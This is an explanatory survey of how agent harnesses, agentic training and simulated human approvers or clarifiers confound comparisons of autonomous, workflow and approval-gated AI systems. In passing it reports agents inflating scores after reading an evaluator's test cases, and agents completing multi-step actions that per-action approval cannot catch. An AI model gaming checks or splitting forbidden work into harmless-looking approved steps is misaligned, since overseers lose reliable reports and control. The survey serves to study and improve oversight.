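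Their benchmark results compare EvoTrias with systems that build each candidate in a single call, but the systems also differ in their rules for directing the search. The main comparison gave each system 50 candidates and the same number of official evaluations, which favours EvoTrias because it spends a whole agent run on each candidate. The researchers then matched token use on two tasks, which gave the single-call systems between 102 and 158 candidates. EvoTrias stayed ahead, but on the filtering task its lead over AdaEvolve, the best single-call system, shrank from 0.037 to 0.006, about the size of the variation between runs. Autonomy in building therefore had no clear advantage on that task once token use was equal.

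The experiment on judging shows that too much feedback can raise an agent's scores on known test cases far more than on new ones. When three agent systems could read the evaluator's source code, including its fixed test cases, their scores on the filtering task rose by 0.093 on average. On new kinds of signals, the average gain was only 0.009, and EvoTrias did slightly worse than when the evaluator was private. An experimenter who gives one arm richer feedback should therefore score every arm on cases that the feedback did not reveal.

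## Is the model really fixed if it was trained for one harness?

In the FlowSteer experiment, training a model to use its freedom raised scores far more than the freedom alone did. Developers now give most of their models a lot of this training before release. One arm of a comparison can therefore have an advantage even when both use the same weights, because the model has practised working that way. A model that learned to fix bugs by editing files and running commands in a loop may do badly even in a good workflow if it asks for a patch in an unfamiliar format.

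### How agentic post-training works

A language model first learns to predict text. *Agentic post-training* then trains it on multi-step tasks that involve tools, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of successful agent runs, which often come from another model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and learns from the results.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the second stage of training for two models. For each attempt at a task, the training system starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the task's files. The model works on the task through a harness, a checking program scores the result, and the system deletes the container. Several thousand containers run at once. The model trains in the same harness that the developer ships to customers, with the same tools and message format.

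A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose ten attempts at a bug produce three fixes, with a reward of 1 for a fix and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.3, so each success counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3 (GRPO also rescales these numbers). Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including sound debugging and the use of the harness's tool names and its way of editing files. Because the reward depends only on whether the bug was fixed, it reinforces general skill together with habits that only suit this harness.

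*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model, warns that training in a single harness may tie a model's strategies to that harness. *Orchard* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a coding model called Scale-SWE produced invalid output in every harness except its own, so its success rate in the others could not be measured. An experimenter could not learn anything about workflows by testing such a model in one.

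### Adding a better harness after training

The most systematic evidence comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models in three harnesses. The sparse harness gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also listed the tools that would work at each moment, and the rich one added fuller descriptions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying. The model chose its own actions in all three, so the harnesses differed in how much information they gave the model but not in how much autonomy it had.

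The researchers trained each model with GRPO and with GiGPO, a related method that also assigns credit to individual steps. The table shows the percentage of 274 test tasks the models completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model and method | Trained and tested in sparse harness | Trained in sparse, tested in rich | Trained and tested in rich harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
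| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 | 67.6 | 82.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |

The 3B model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness gained only 2 points from the rich harness. Training with the rich harness from the start added 16.5 points, so testing only the sparse-trained model would underestimate the rich harness's benefit. The 7B model gained almost 22 points from the rich harness before any of this training, but nothing after GRPO training in the sparse one. The effect was smaller for the 7B model trained with GiGPO, which scored only 4.7 points lower when the rich harness was introduced only after training.

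Kim and colleagues also took the 3B model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness and trained it for 100 more steps in the rich one, a fifth of the original number. Its score rose from 67.6 to 75.9 per cent. This was still 6 points below the model trained only in the rich harness, even though the adapted model had trained for longer in total.

Familiarity with the harness explains only part of this gap. The 3B model trained in the sparse harness never learned to complete two-object tasks, and it still completed none when the researchers added the rich harness afterwards. The model trained in the rich harness completed 62 per cent of them. These tasks account for about 9 of the 14.5 points between late and early use of the rich harness. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, so the rich harness may have helped mainly by making success possible during training.

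A second test isolates familiarity better by keeping the tasks the same but changing the form of the tool calls. It merged 13 simple tools into 5 general ones, so that "Go to drawer 1", for example, became an option of a tool for handling containers and surfaces. The 7B model trained with GRPO in the sparse harness fell from 55.6 to 2.7 per cent. The untrained model scored 13.5 per cent with the new tools, so training had made the model worse at using a format it had not practised. With GiGPO in the sparse harness, 81 per cent of the model's calls were invalid, often because it called nonexistent tools such as "GoToLocation". With GiGPO in the rich harness, almost 96 per cent of the calls had a valid form, and the score fell only from 86.9 to 69.6 per cent.

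The same pattern appeared on a simulated shopping site. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized models trained for narrow jobs, and a frontier model trained on many tool formats would probably perform better after such a change. But a workflow that has the model fill in a fixed form instead of making tool calls changes the format in a similar way, and a large drop in performance there could come from the form.

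### How much trained models depend on their own harness

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a method that improves a harness and a model in turn, using command-line tasks. The researchers tested three versions of the model Qwen3.5-9B on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, which they had not used for training. Each version ran both in mini-SWE-agent, a third-party harness, and in the harness that *CoTrace* paired with it. The scores are percentages of bugs fixed.

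| Version of the model | mini-SWE-agent | Its paired harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7 | 37.3 | 2.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.7 | 35.0 | 10.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 41.0 | 4.3 |

In mini-SWE-agent, supervised fine-tuning seems to have lowered the model's score by 10 points. In the paired harness, the drop is about 2. Much of the difference comes from runs that ended without a patch, which fell from 155 to 64 when the fine-tuned model moved to its paired harness. The original model gained 2.6 points from the same move, so the new harness is probably only slightly better in general, and most of the fine-tuned model's 10-point gain probably comes from the match between model and harness. The version trained by reinforcement learning gained under 2 points more than the original, or about five bugs, which could be chance.

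Training doesn't always tie a model to its harness. In another test, the researchers ran the original model and a fine-tuned version in each of two harnesses on 102 command-line tasks. The original solved 78 tasks in the old harness and 82 in the new one, while the fine-tuned version solved 82 and 86, a gain of four in each harness. But the new harness was a revision of the old one, so the model had less to adjust to than in mini-SWE-agent.

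Chen and colleagues tested a larger grid of model and harness versions for HarnessForge, their system that revises harnesses and trains models together. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, the final model in its own harness succeeded on 77.2 per cent of tasks. The same model averaged 71.1 per cent in earlier harnesses, and earlier versions of the model averaged 71.9 per cent in the final harness. The starting pair had scored 69.3 per cent, so most of the improvement disappeared when the final model or harness was paired with earlier versions of the other. But the success rates imply that the test had only 114 tasks, so the matched pair's advantage was about six or seven tasks.

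A model seems to absorb some kinds of help during training but still needs the harness to provide others. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained a coding model with written advice for each task, extra tools, and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points). The gains from the advice remained when the researchers removed it after training, but removing the tools and hooks lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. A bounded configuration that removes tools the model trained with will therefore show a loss that is partly due to that training.

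### Harnesses built around another model's habits

A harness can also be fitted to a model whose weights never change. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had an automatic optimizer build harnesses for models that repair security flaws, then swapped the harnesses between models. On 200 flaws from the benchmark SEC-bench, the harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points, while GPT-OSS-120B's own harness raised it by 32.2 points, to 91.8 per cent.

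The contrast between −12.2 and +32.2 exaggerates the effect of fit, because different optimizers built the two harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 built the one for GPT-OSS-120B, while Muse-Glimmer-30B built its own. When Muse-Glimmer-30B built a harness for GPT-OSS-120B, the gain was only 3.8 points. The harness Muse-Glimmer-30B built for itself did not improve that model's score, which was already 87.5 per cent, but raised the weaker Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points. Lbath and colleagues think the harness contained general repair procedures that the weaker model lacked. A poor fit can clearly do harm, but a harness built for one model may suit another better.

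The logs show that models need different harnesses because they fail in different ways. Gemma-4-31B tended to repeat itself, and 45 per cent of its runs reached a limit before it submitted a patch, so code that interrupts repeated commands helps it. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B stopped early, after a median of 16 steps, and benefits from code that prevents it from stopping before a check succeeds. GPT-OSS-120B kept damaging files with a general text-editing command until the optimizer added a patch tool, which Lbath and colleagues describe as the interface the model expected. It probably expected that tool because its training had included a similar one.

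*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a harness that researchers developed with GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, then ran unchanged with GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning levels and with three other models. All five configurations did better on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 than they had with the starting harness. The three other models gained more than GPT-5.4, which gained only 2.3 points, or two tasks, at each of its two other levels. Still, the results count against the idea that a harness tuned on one model generally harms others.

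### CORE-Bench and METR point in different directions

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested many models on it using CORE-Agent, a harness designed to be the same for every model. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The team's note *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms this and gives scores for four Claude models.

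| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 | almost −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |

Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in the standard harness, below the older Opus 4.1, but 78 per cent in Claude Code. The team later corrected grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95 per cent, but the fair comparison with 42 is still 78 because both scores come from the original grading.

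The team offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The figures don't fit the first explanation neatly. Sonnet 4 already gained 14 points from Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 gained only 4 more, while the effect for Opus changed by about 45 points between versions. If Anthropic had tuned the whole 4.5 series to its harness, one would expect a larger change for Sonnet too. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the second explanation directly.

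METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, found no such advantage in February 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it about half the time. A METR researcher compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. They also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and in Triframe, a METR harness in which the model proposes several actions and rates them before carrying one out.

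To allow for chance, the researcher recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant. The token limit probably didn't hold Claude Code back, because raising it from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the result.

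METR's explanation is that developers build these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without anyone present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed a plan that had turned out badly and submitted the result without trying another approach. METR's connections to the two products were also imperfect. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in it, though the researcher doubts its time horizon would have more than doubled.

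The two results are compatible. If Opus 4.5 depended heavily on Claude Code, it should have struggled in ReAct, but it did not. ReAct gives the model few detailed instructions, so METR's result is consistent with CORE-Agent's instructions being the main problem on CORE-Bench. But the tasks also differ, and any benefit from training in Claude Code could have cancelled out the drawbacks of using it unattended. Both cases compare autonomous harnesses, so they don't show how much a model like Opus 4.5 would lose in a workflow, which resembles its training less than an autonomous harness does.

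### What an experimenter can do about it

The simplest precaution is to run several harnesses in each arm, including an agent loop that the model's developer did not build. Suppose a model fixes 70 per cent of bugs in its native harness, 66 per cent in a third-party loop and 62 per cent in a workflow. Up to 4 points of the native agent's 8-point lead could come from the native harness, either because the model trained in it or because it is better designed. The confound would remain, because a third-party loop still has much in common with the model's training. Averaging over ten agents and ten workflows would not remove the advantage that agent loops get from this similarity.

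Training a model in several harnesses makes it less dependent on any one of them. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen3 model on the same tasks, one in a single harness and the other in three. The copy trained in one harness improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in the two harnesses it had never used, while the copy trained in all three improved by 9.5 and 20.3 points there. Some of the skill therefore transferred to new harnesses, but training in those harnesses added much more. *Harness-S* (2026) also found that the gains from its training method carried over to two outside harnesses, though scores there stayed below those in a version of the training harness.

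Training on varied harnesses mostly makes a model better at working as an agent. The harnesses in *MiMo-V2.6* all start from the same minimal agent loop, and the Laguna developers added records from three other coding agents. A model trained this way may move easily between Claude Code and OpenCode but still have little practice at completing one step of a workflow.

A more direct check is to compare versions of the model from before and after agentic training. If the agent leads the workflow by 3 points with the earlier version and by 12 with the later one, training has added 9 points to the gap. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) has a suitable design for measuring such changes. It tests each version of a model on 500 bugs in the four harnesses used for training and in a fifth held out of training, and reports the gains separately. However, early versions may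 be too weak to show a difference between the arms. The untrained 3B model in ALFWorld completed only 1.3 per cent of tasks in the sparse harness. Developers of commercial models also rarely release early versions.

If the weights are available, an experimenter can give every arm the same short amount of adaptation training, on tasks kept out of the test. This helps, but how much varies widely. For the 3B model in ALFWorld, adaptation closed 57 per cent of the gap between late and early use of the rich harness under GiGPO, and 37 per cent under GRPO. With the middle harness, it closed only about 16 per cent under either method. An experimenter should plot the score against the amount of adaptation and, if an arm is still improving at the end, report that its measured loss in score is probably too high.

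### A model trained for a workflow

The most thorough remedy is to train a model for the bounded arm from the start. Moonshot AI did something close to this with Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) describes an Agentless-style workflow with two roles. A "BugFixer" finds the relevant files and writes a patch, and a "TestWriter" writes a test that should fail before the fix and pass after it. Code then runs the tests and picks a patch.

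The model was first trained on about 150 billion tokens, many of them from real code changes rewritten in the workflow's format. It was then trained to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek R1, and finally to write patches and tests through reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if a patch passed the project's tests, or if a test failed on the buggy code and passed once the correct fix was applied, and 0 otherwise.

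In a workflow that generated 40 patches and 40 tests per bug, Kimi-Dev fixed 60.4 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a workflow at the time. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent, and the adapted model fixed 48.6 per cent in a single attempt in SWE-agent. The workflow fixed almost the same share, 48.0 per cent, when it was limited to one patch and one test. Comparing the agent with the 60.4 per cent result would be misleading, because the workflow had 40 tries at a patch.

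This near tie is encouraging for workflows, but it doesn't isolate what autonomy adds. The model had far more training for the workflow than for the agent loop, and no reinforcement learning as an agent. On the other hand, an agent attempt could take up to 100 turns, so it may have used more computation than one pass through the workflow. The agent also gained more from repeated attempts. It fixed 74.0 per cent of bugs at least once in ten attempts, while the workflow took 30 to reach 73.8 per cent.

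When Yang and colleagues put the intermediate versions of Kimi-Dev into the agent loop without agent fine-tuning, the version that had finished reinforcement learning did worse than the version before it. They suspect that it had adapted too closely to the workflow's input and output format. After fine-tuning, the finished version was the best in nearly every test, and it matched the top score of the original Qwen model with about one forty-eighth as many tokens of agent training. Training in the workflow had taught it useful skills, such as finding the faulty code, but also habits that kept it from using those skills in the agent loop until it was fine-tuned. An agent-trained model could have the same problem in a workflow.

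### Two different costs of a limit

A comparison that uses today's weights measures the cost of bounding a model that its developer trained to be an agent. The cost of bounding a model trained for bounded use is a different quantity. Let m_A be a model trained as an agent and m_W a model with equal training for a workflow, starting from the same point. With A and W for the two arms and the scorer held fixed,

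cost with today's model = S(m_A, A) − S(m_A, W),

cost with a retrained model = S(m_A, A) − S(m_W, W).

Suppose the agent-trained model fixes 70 per cent of bugs as an agent and 58 per cent in a workflow, and a workflow-trained version fixes 66 per cent in the workflow. Moving from the agent to the workflow then lowers the fix rate by 12 percentage points without retraining and by 4 points with it. The 8-point difference comes from using the agent-trained model outside the conditions it was trained for.

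A company that rents a commercial model and can't retrain it needs the 12-point figure, because it would lose that much by choosing the workflow now. A developer deciding what kind of system to build over the next few years, or a government considering a lasting limit on autonomy, needs the 4-point figure. Using the 12-point figure for those decisions could overstate the lasting disadvantage of bounded systems.

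Retraining the model for the workflow won't necessarily reduce the performance lost by bounding it, though. Skills carried over from Kimi-Dev's workflow to the agent loop, and skills learned as an agent may carry over to workflows just as well. Agentic training might even teach more about debugging than practice on separate steps does, in which case the agent-trained model would outscore the workflow-trained one even in the workflow. Yang and colleagues also point out that workflow steps are easier to train, because each is a single response with its own check, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it earns any reward. The workflow could therefore score higher when both get little training, then lose its lead once the agent has been trained enough.

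## How can an approval-gated arm be tested with simulated humans?

Most of the experiments described so far leave out one of the four arms, approval-gated execution, in which the model's actions run only after a person approves them. Reviewing those actions takes a lot of time. Suppose an experimenter runs 200 bugs three times each and the agent asks for ten approvals per run. A person who spends 30 seconds on each request would need 50 hours. People also change during an experiment, because they get tired and may remember the answer by the second run of a bug.

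Experimenters therefore tend to drop the gated arm or replace the person with a language model. Huyut did the latter in the simulated bank, using a second copy of the same model. A simulated human makes the arm affordable and easy to repeat, but the measured effect of the gate depends on what information the simulated human has, how it behaves and how often it is wrong.

### Approvers and clarifiers

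The person in a gated arm can do two jobs. An *approver* accepts or rejects a proposed action, and a *clarifier* supplies facts that the agent lacks. For the login bug, an approver decides whether the edit goes in, while a clarifier answers questions such as whether the site should also refuse a missing password. A real colleague might do both in one conversation, but the jobs affect the score differently because an approver can stop a bad action or block a good one, whereas a clarifier makes the task easier.

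A rejection that comes with a reason can also help the agent solve the task. After a bare "no", the agent has to work out what was wrong, but "no, the fault is in the shared library" gives away part of the solution. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems with runtime approval and found that most ask for approval of one command or call at a time. The simplest offer only "allow" and "deny", while others have graded options. An experimenter should copy the options of the product under study and decide in advance how much a rejection may explain.

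The approver's view of earlier actions also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot catch violations that build up over several steps. An agent might get permission to copy salary data into a folder and, an hour later, to share that folder with a client. Each request looks harmless alone, so a simulated approver that sees only the latest action will miss the problem, however good its judgement is.

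### When the clarifier knows too much

A clarifier can give the gated arm knowledge that the other arms don't have. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent system designed for human involvement, shows how large this effect can be. Its agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 162 GAIA questions in three conditions:

- Working alone, they got 30.3 per cent right.
- With a simulated user that ran on the stronger model o4-mini, they got 42.6 per cent right.
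- With a simulated user that ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it, they got 51.9 per cent right.

The simulated user could comment on the agents' plan, answer requests for help and supply a final answer if the agents had none. Results improved when the simulated user ran on o4-mini and when it had a written plan, but neither gain isolates the effect of human involvement. Using o4-mini brings in a better model, so the base model is no longer fixed. The written plan gives the simulated user notes on how to solve the question, often including the answer. Even after careful tuning of the prompt, the simulated user gave the answer away in 6 per cent of tasks.

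The researchers call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But the true value could easily be lower, because few people have a written solution to a problem they give an agent.

The remedy is another autonomous arm that gets the same facts at the start. Let A₀ be the score of the autonomous arm without the facts, A₁ its score with them, and G the score of the gated arm whose clarifier holds them. Then

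G − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (G − A₁).

The first bracket is the value of the facts. Only the second bracket measures the effect of working through a person.

The confound can also make the gated arm look worse. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on sales and customer-service tasks in business software. Leading agents completed about 58 per cent of the tasks when they got the request in a single message, and about 35 per cent when a simulated user gave the details bit by bit. An experimenter who used the single-message version for the autonomous arm and the conversation for the gated arm would find that the gated arm scored about 23 percentage points lower. Much of that gap could come from facts that the agent never got from the simulated user.

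### Ambig-SWE

The most useful published design for separating these effects comes from Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*. They took the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a short summary, with instructions to leave out the details a coding agent would need. They then ran six models in OpenHands in three settings:

- In the **Full** setting, the agent gets the original report and hints from the developers' discussion of the bug. It can't ask questions.
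- In the **Hidden** setting, the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- In the **Interaction** setting, the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user, which is GPT-4o playing the person who reported the bug.

The simulated user had the full report, the hints and a list of the files the real fix changed. It was prompted to answer from this material, or to reply that it didn't have the information. The agent could consult it at most three times.

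All six models fixed significantly more bugs in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden one, with relative gains of up to 74 per cent, but significantly fewer than in the Full setting. The table shows how close each model came to its own Full score and how often it fixed the bug with and without learning which files to change.

| Model | Interaction score as a share of Full score | Bugs where the model learned the file locations | Fixed without locations | Fixed with locations |
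|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | up to 80% | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | not stated | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 59% | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The 74 per cent gain mostly measures the value of the missing facts, because the Hidden arm had no way to get them. Comparing Interaction with Full shows what is lost or gained by going through a person. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about a tenth of its Full score in Interaction, and Llama lost almost half.

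Even that comparison is not quite fair, because the simulated user knew which files to change and the agent in the Full setting did not. Vijayvargiya and colleagues consider the locations redundant, since an agent can find them by searching the code. For the strong models, the advantage was probably small. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did almost 22 points better when it learned the locations, but it learned them on only 9 per cent of the bugs. If the locations caused the whole difference, they added about 2 points to its overall score. For DeepSeek-v2, the same calculation gives 2.6 points, a large share of its total of roughly 7. The bugs on which the models learned the locations may also have been easier or harder than the rest, since the models chose when to ask.

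The agents in this experiment had to ask questions, but they rarely did when left to decide. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model a random mix of full and summarised reports and let it choose whether to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, making the right choice 89 per cent of the time under the strongest prompt, but it still asked no questions on 18 per cent of the summarised reports. Under a neutral prompt, that figure was 44 per cent. A clarifier is therefore likely to add less in ordinary use than in the Interaction setting.

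Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per bug, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user answered clarifying questions but never accepted or rejected an edit, so the results don't measure the effect of an approval gate.

### Limiting what the simulated human can say

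Another way to reduce the confound is to restrict the clarifier's answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *InteractComp*, wrote 210 search questions that each fit both a little-known target and a better-known alternative. A simulated user has a hidden text containing the facts that single out the target, but can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent therefore has to come up with a specific guess and test it, rather than just ask for more details.

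The best of 17 models answered 13.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with a best score of 71.5 per cent when the prompt included the hidden text. The main problem was that the models seldom asked questions. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 5 raised accuracy only from 14 to 20 per cent, but forcing the model to ask questions before answering raised it to 40 per cent. The scores are low partly because the researchers revised any question that two of three test models could answer without asking. But the gain from forced questions suggests that a yes-or-no clarifier can give a lot of information to an agent that uses it.

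An agent may not need to ask good questions if the simulated user gives away information too freely. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask follow-up questions for agents working on τ-bench. They warn that an overly helpful simulated user reveals its goal even when asked a generic question, so a model rewarded for uncovering the goal learns to ask vague questions. For training, they wrote a stricter simulated user that reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant.

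In tests with one agent, the trained model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task and raised the success rate from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent. The untrained version asked 4.2 questions, and the success rate was 14.9 per cent.

An experimenter can easily check for this problem by adding an arm in which a script always asks "Can you tell me more?" If that arm does nearly as well as the one in which the agent asks its own questions, the simulated user is revealing the facts without being asked for them specifically.

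### A condition with no user

The clearest test of removing the person from a task comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. It adds 114 telephone-support problems that the agent and a simulated customer have to solve together. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone, for instance by turning off airplane mode.

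In the "no-user" condition, the agent controls both the phone and the account, and receives a ticket that summarises the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower in the normal condition than in the no-user condition, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of communicating with the customer and guiding them.

The agent also has less information in the normal condition, because it doesn't get the ticket, which states the criteria for success. Giving it the ticket in that condition too would show how much of the drop comes from working through another person. The customer carries out some of the steps, so they are neither an approver nor purely a clarifier. The result applies to systems where the model advises and a person acts, but not directly to systems where the model acts after a person agrees.

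Simulator errors may account for some of the drop. Reviewers read 50 of the telephone-support conversations and found simulator errors in 16 per cent of them, while 6 per cent of the 50 had an error serious enough to prevent success. In the airline tasks inherited from τ-bench, the figures were 47 and 13 per cent. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates in telephone support to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

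### How simulated users compare with people

Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people. In one of them, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 9-point gap between two arms could therefore come entirely from using different simulators.

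They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 tasks. The tasks fell into six levels of difficulty, according to how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. Across these levels, the simulated success rate was 50 per cent by design. With American participants the overall rate was close, at 45.2 per cent, but the rates at each level differed from the simulated rates by 15 points on average. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

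Part of this mismatch is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts, so rerunning the simulator would also produce some successes on the "hardest" tasks. Each level also had only three tasks. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain by chance. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

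In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks and 31 models as simulated users. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The best one, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Simulated users were more cooperative than people, varied less, and gave more of their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above its rate with people.

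The index averages six components, and some matter more than others for comparing arms. Simulators did worst on communication style, which includes politeness and punctuation. They did much better on whether the agent succeeded at the same kinds of tasks as it did with people. GPT-4o's error on that component was 0.096, not much above the 0.081 between groups of people. A simulator can sound unlike a person and still give a fair estimate of success rates. But cooperative behaviour is a serious flaw in an approver, whose job includes objecting when something looks wrong.

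A simulated user can also fail to follow its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often a simulated user obeyed every rule in its brief, such as not giving information before the agent asks for it. It tested seven models as the user on 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent depending on the simulator, and the simulated user broke at least one rule in 24.4 per cent of the agent's successful runs.

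The simulators' most common violation of their briefs was giving information too early. This hardly changed the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it did less of the work the task was meant to test. The agent succeeded on 94.7 per cent of the telephone-support tasks with two of the simulators, although one obeyed its brief in only 47 per cent of conversations and the other in 74 per cent.

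Jain and Sandhu measure adherence to instructions, not realism, so a simulator could follow its brief perfectly and still be more patient than any real customer. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the scoring rules, and only one researcher checked a sample by hand. A score like this is still useful for a gated arm, because an approver or clarifier that reveals more than its brief allows brings back the information confound.

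### What is known about simulated approvers

Few studies directly test simulated approvers. The studies of people above concern customers who state a request and answer questions, and none checks whether a model would accept and reject the same actions as a human reviewer. The closest evidence comes from experiments with scripted decisions or automatic checks.

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a script as the approver to test whether approval decisions take effect. They ran three models at 100 points in retail tasks where an agent needs approval, once with "approve" and once with "reject" at each point. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. In most of the seven failures, the agent asked again about something the user had already approved, in one case because it had just disclosed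 a price difference.

The software around the model caused more trouble. After a pause, one version of the framework CrewAI recorded approvals but did not resume some of the approved steps, and lost 336 of 672 approved actions. The researchers had repeated a limited set of cases many times, so this 50% loss is not the failure rate in ordinary use. An experimenter whose harness had this fault would measure a large loss and could wrongly blame it on human oversight. After a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went ahead. In four of 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, the action went ahead even after a rejection, and three of those four never checked the reviewer's answer.

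A different kind of automatic reviewer had little effect on success. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on τ-bench, both as plain agents and with the same model also planning each step and checking each action before it ran. With GPT-OSS-20B, airline success was 22.7 per cent for the plain agent and 23.3 per cent when the checker also had the company's rules. Across both models and both sets of tasks, adding the checker changed success by at most 3.4 percentage points and multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

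A rejection by itself did little to lower the success rate. Runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for runs with neither a rejection nor any other error. The paper emphasises that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but these models rarely succeeded even without one.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports much larger gains from a harness called JevAct, which checks an agent's proposed changes to records and its attempts to give up, and sends doubtful ones back with an explanation. All eight models improved on the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench. The share of these tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5 to 80.7 per cent. On the airline tasks, the same measure rose for four models and fell for two.

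JevAct is partly a clarifier, because its explanations name troubleshooting steps that the agent has not tried. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the checks in advance from the company's rules, so weaker agents got help from a stronger model. The gains therefore come from the guidance and the gate together. The researchers switched off the check on giving up for the airline tasks, because in earlier tests it had wrongly objected to 26 per cent of decisions to give up in otherwise successful runs. Wrong objections at that rate could cancel the benefit of the approver's correct rejections.

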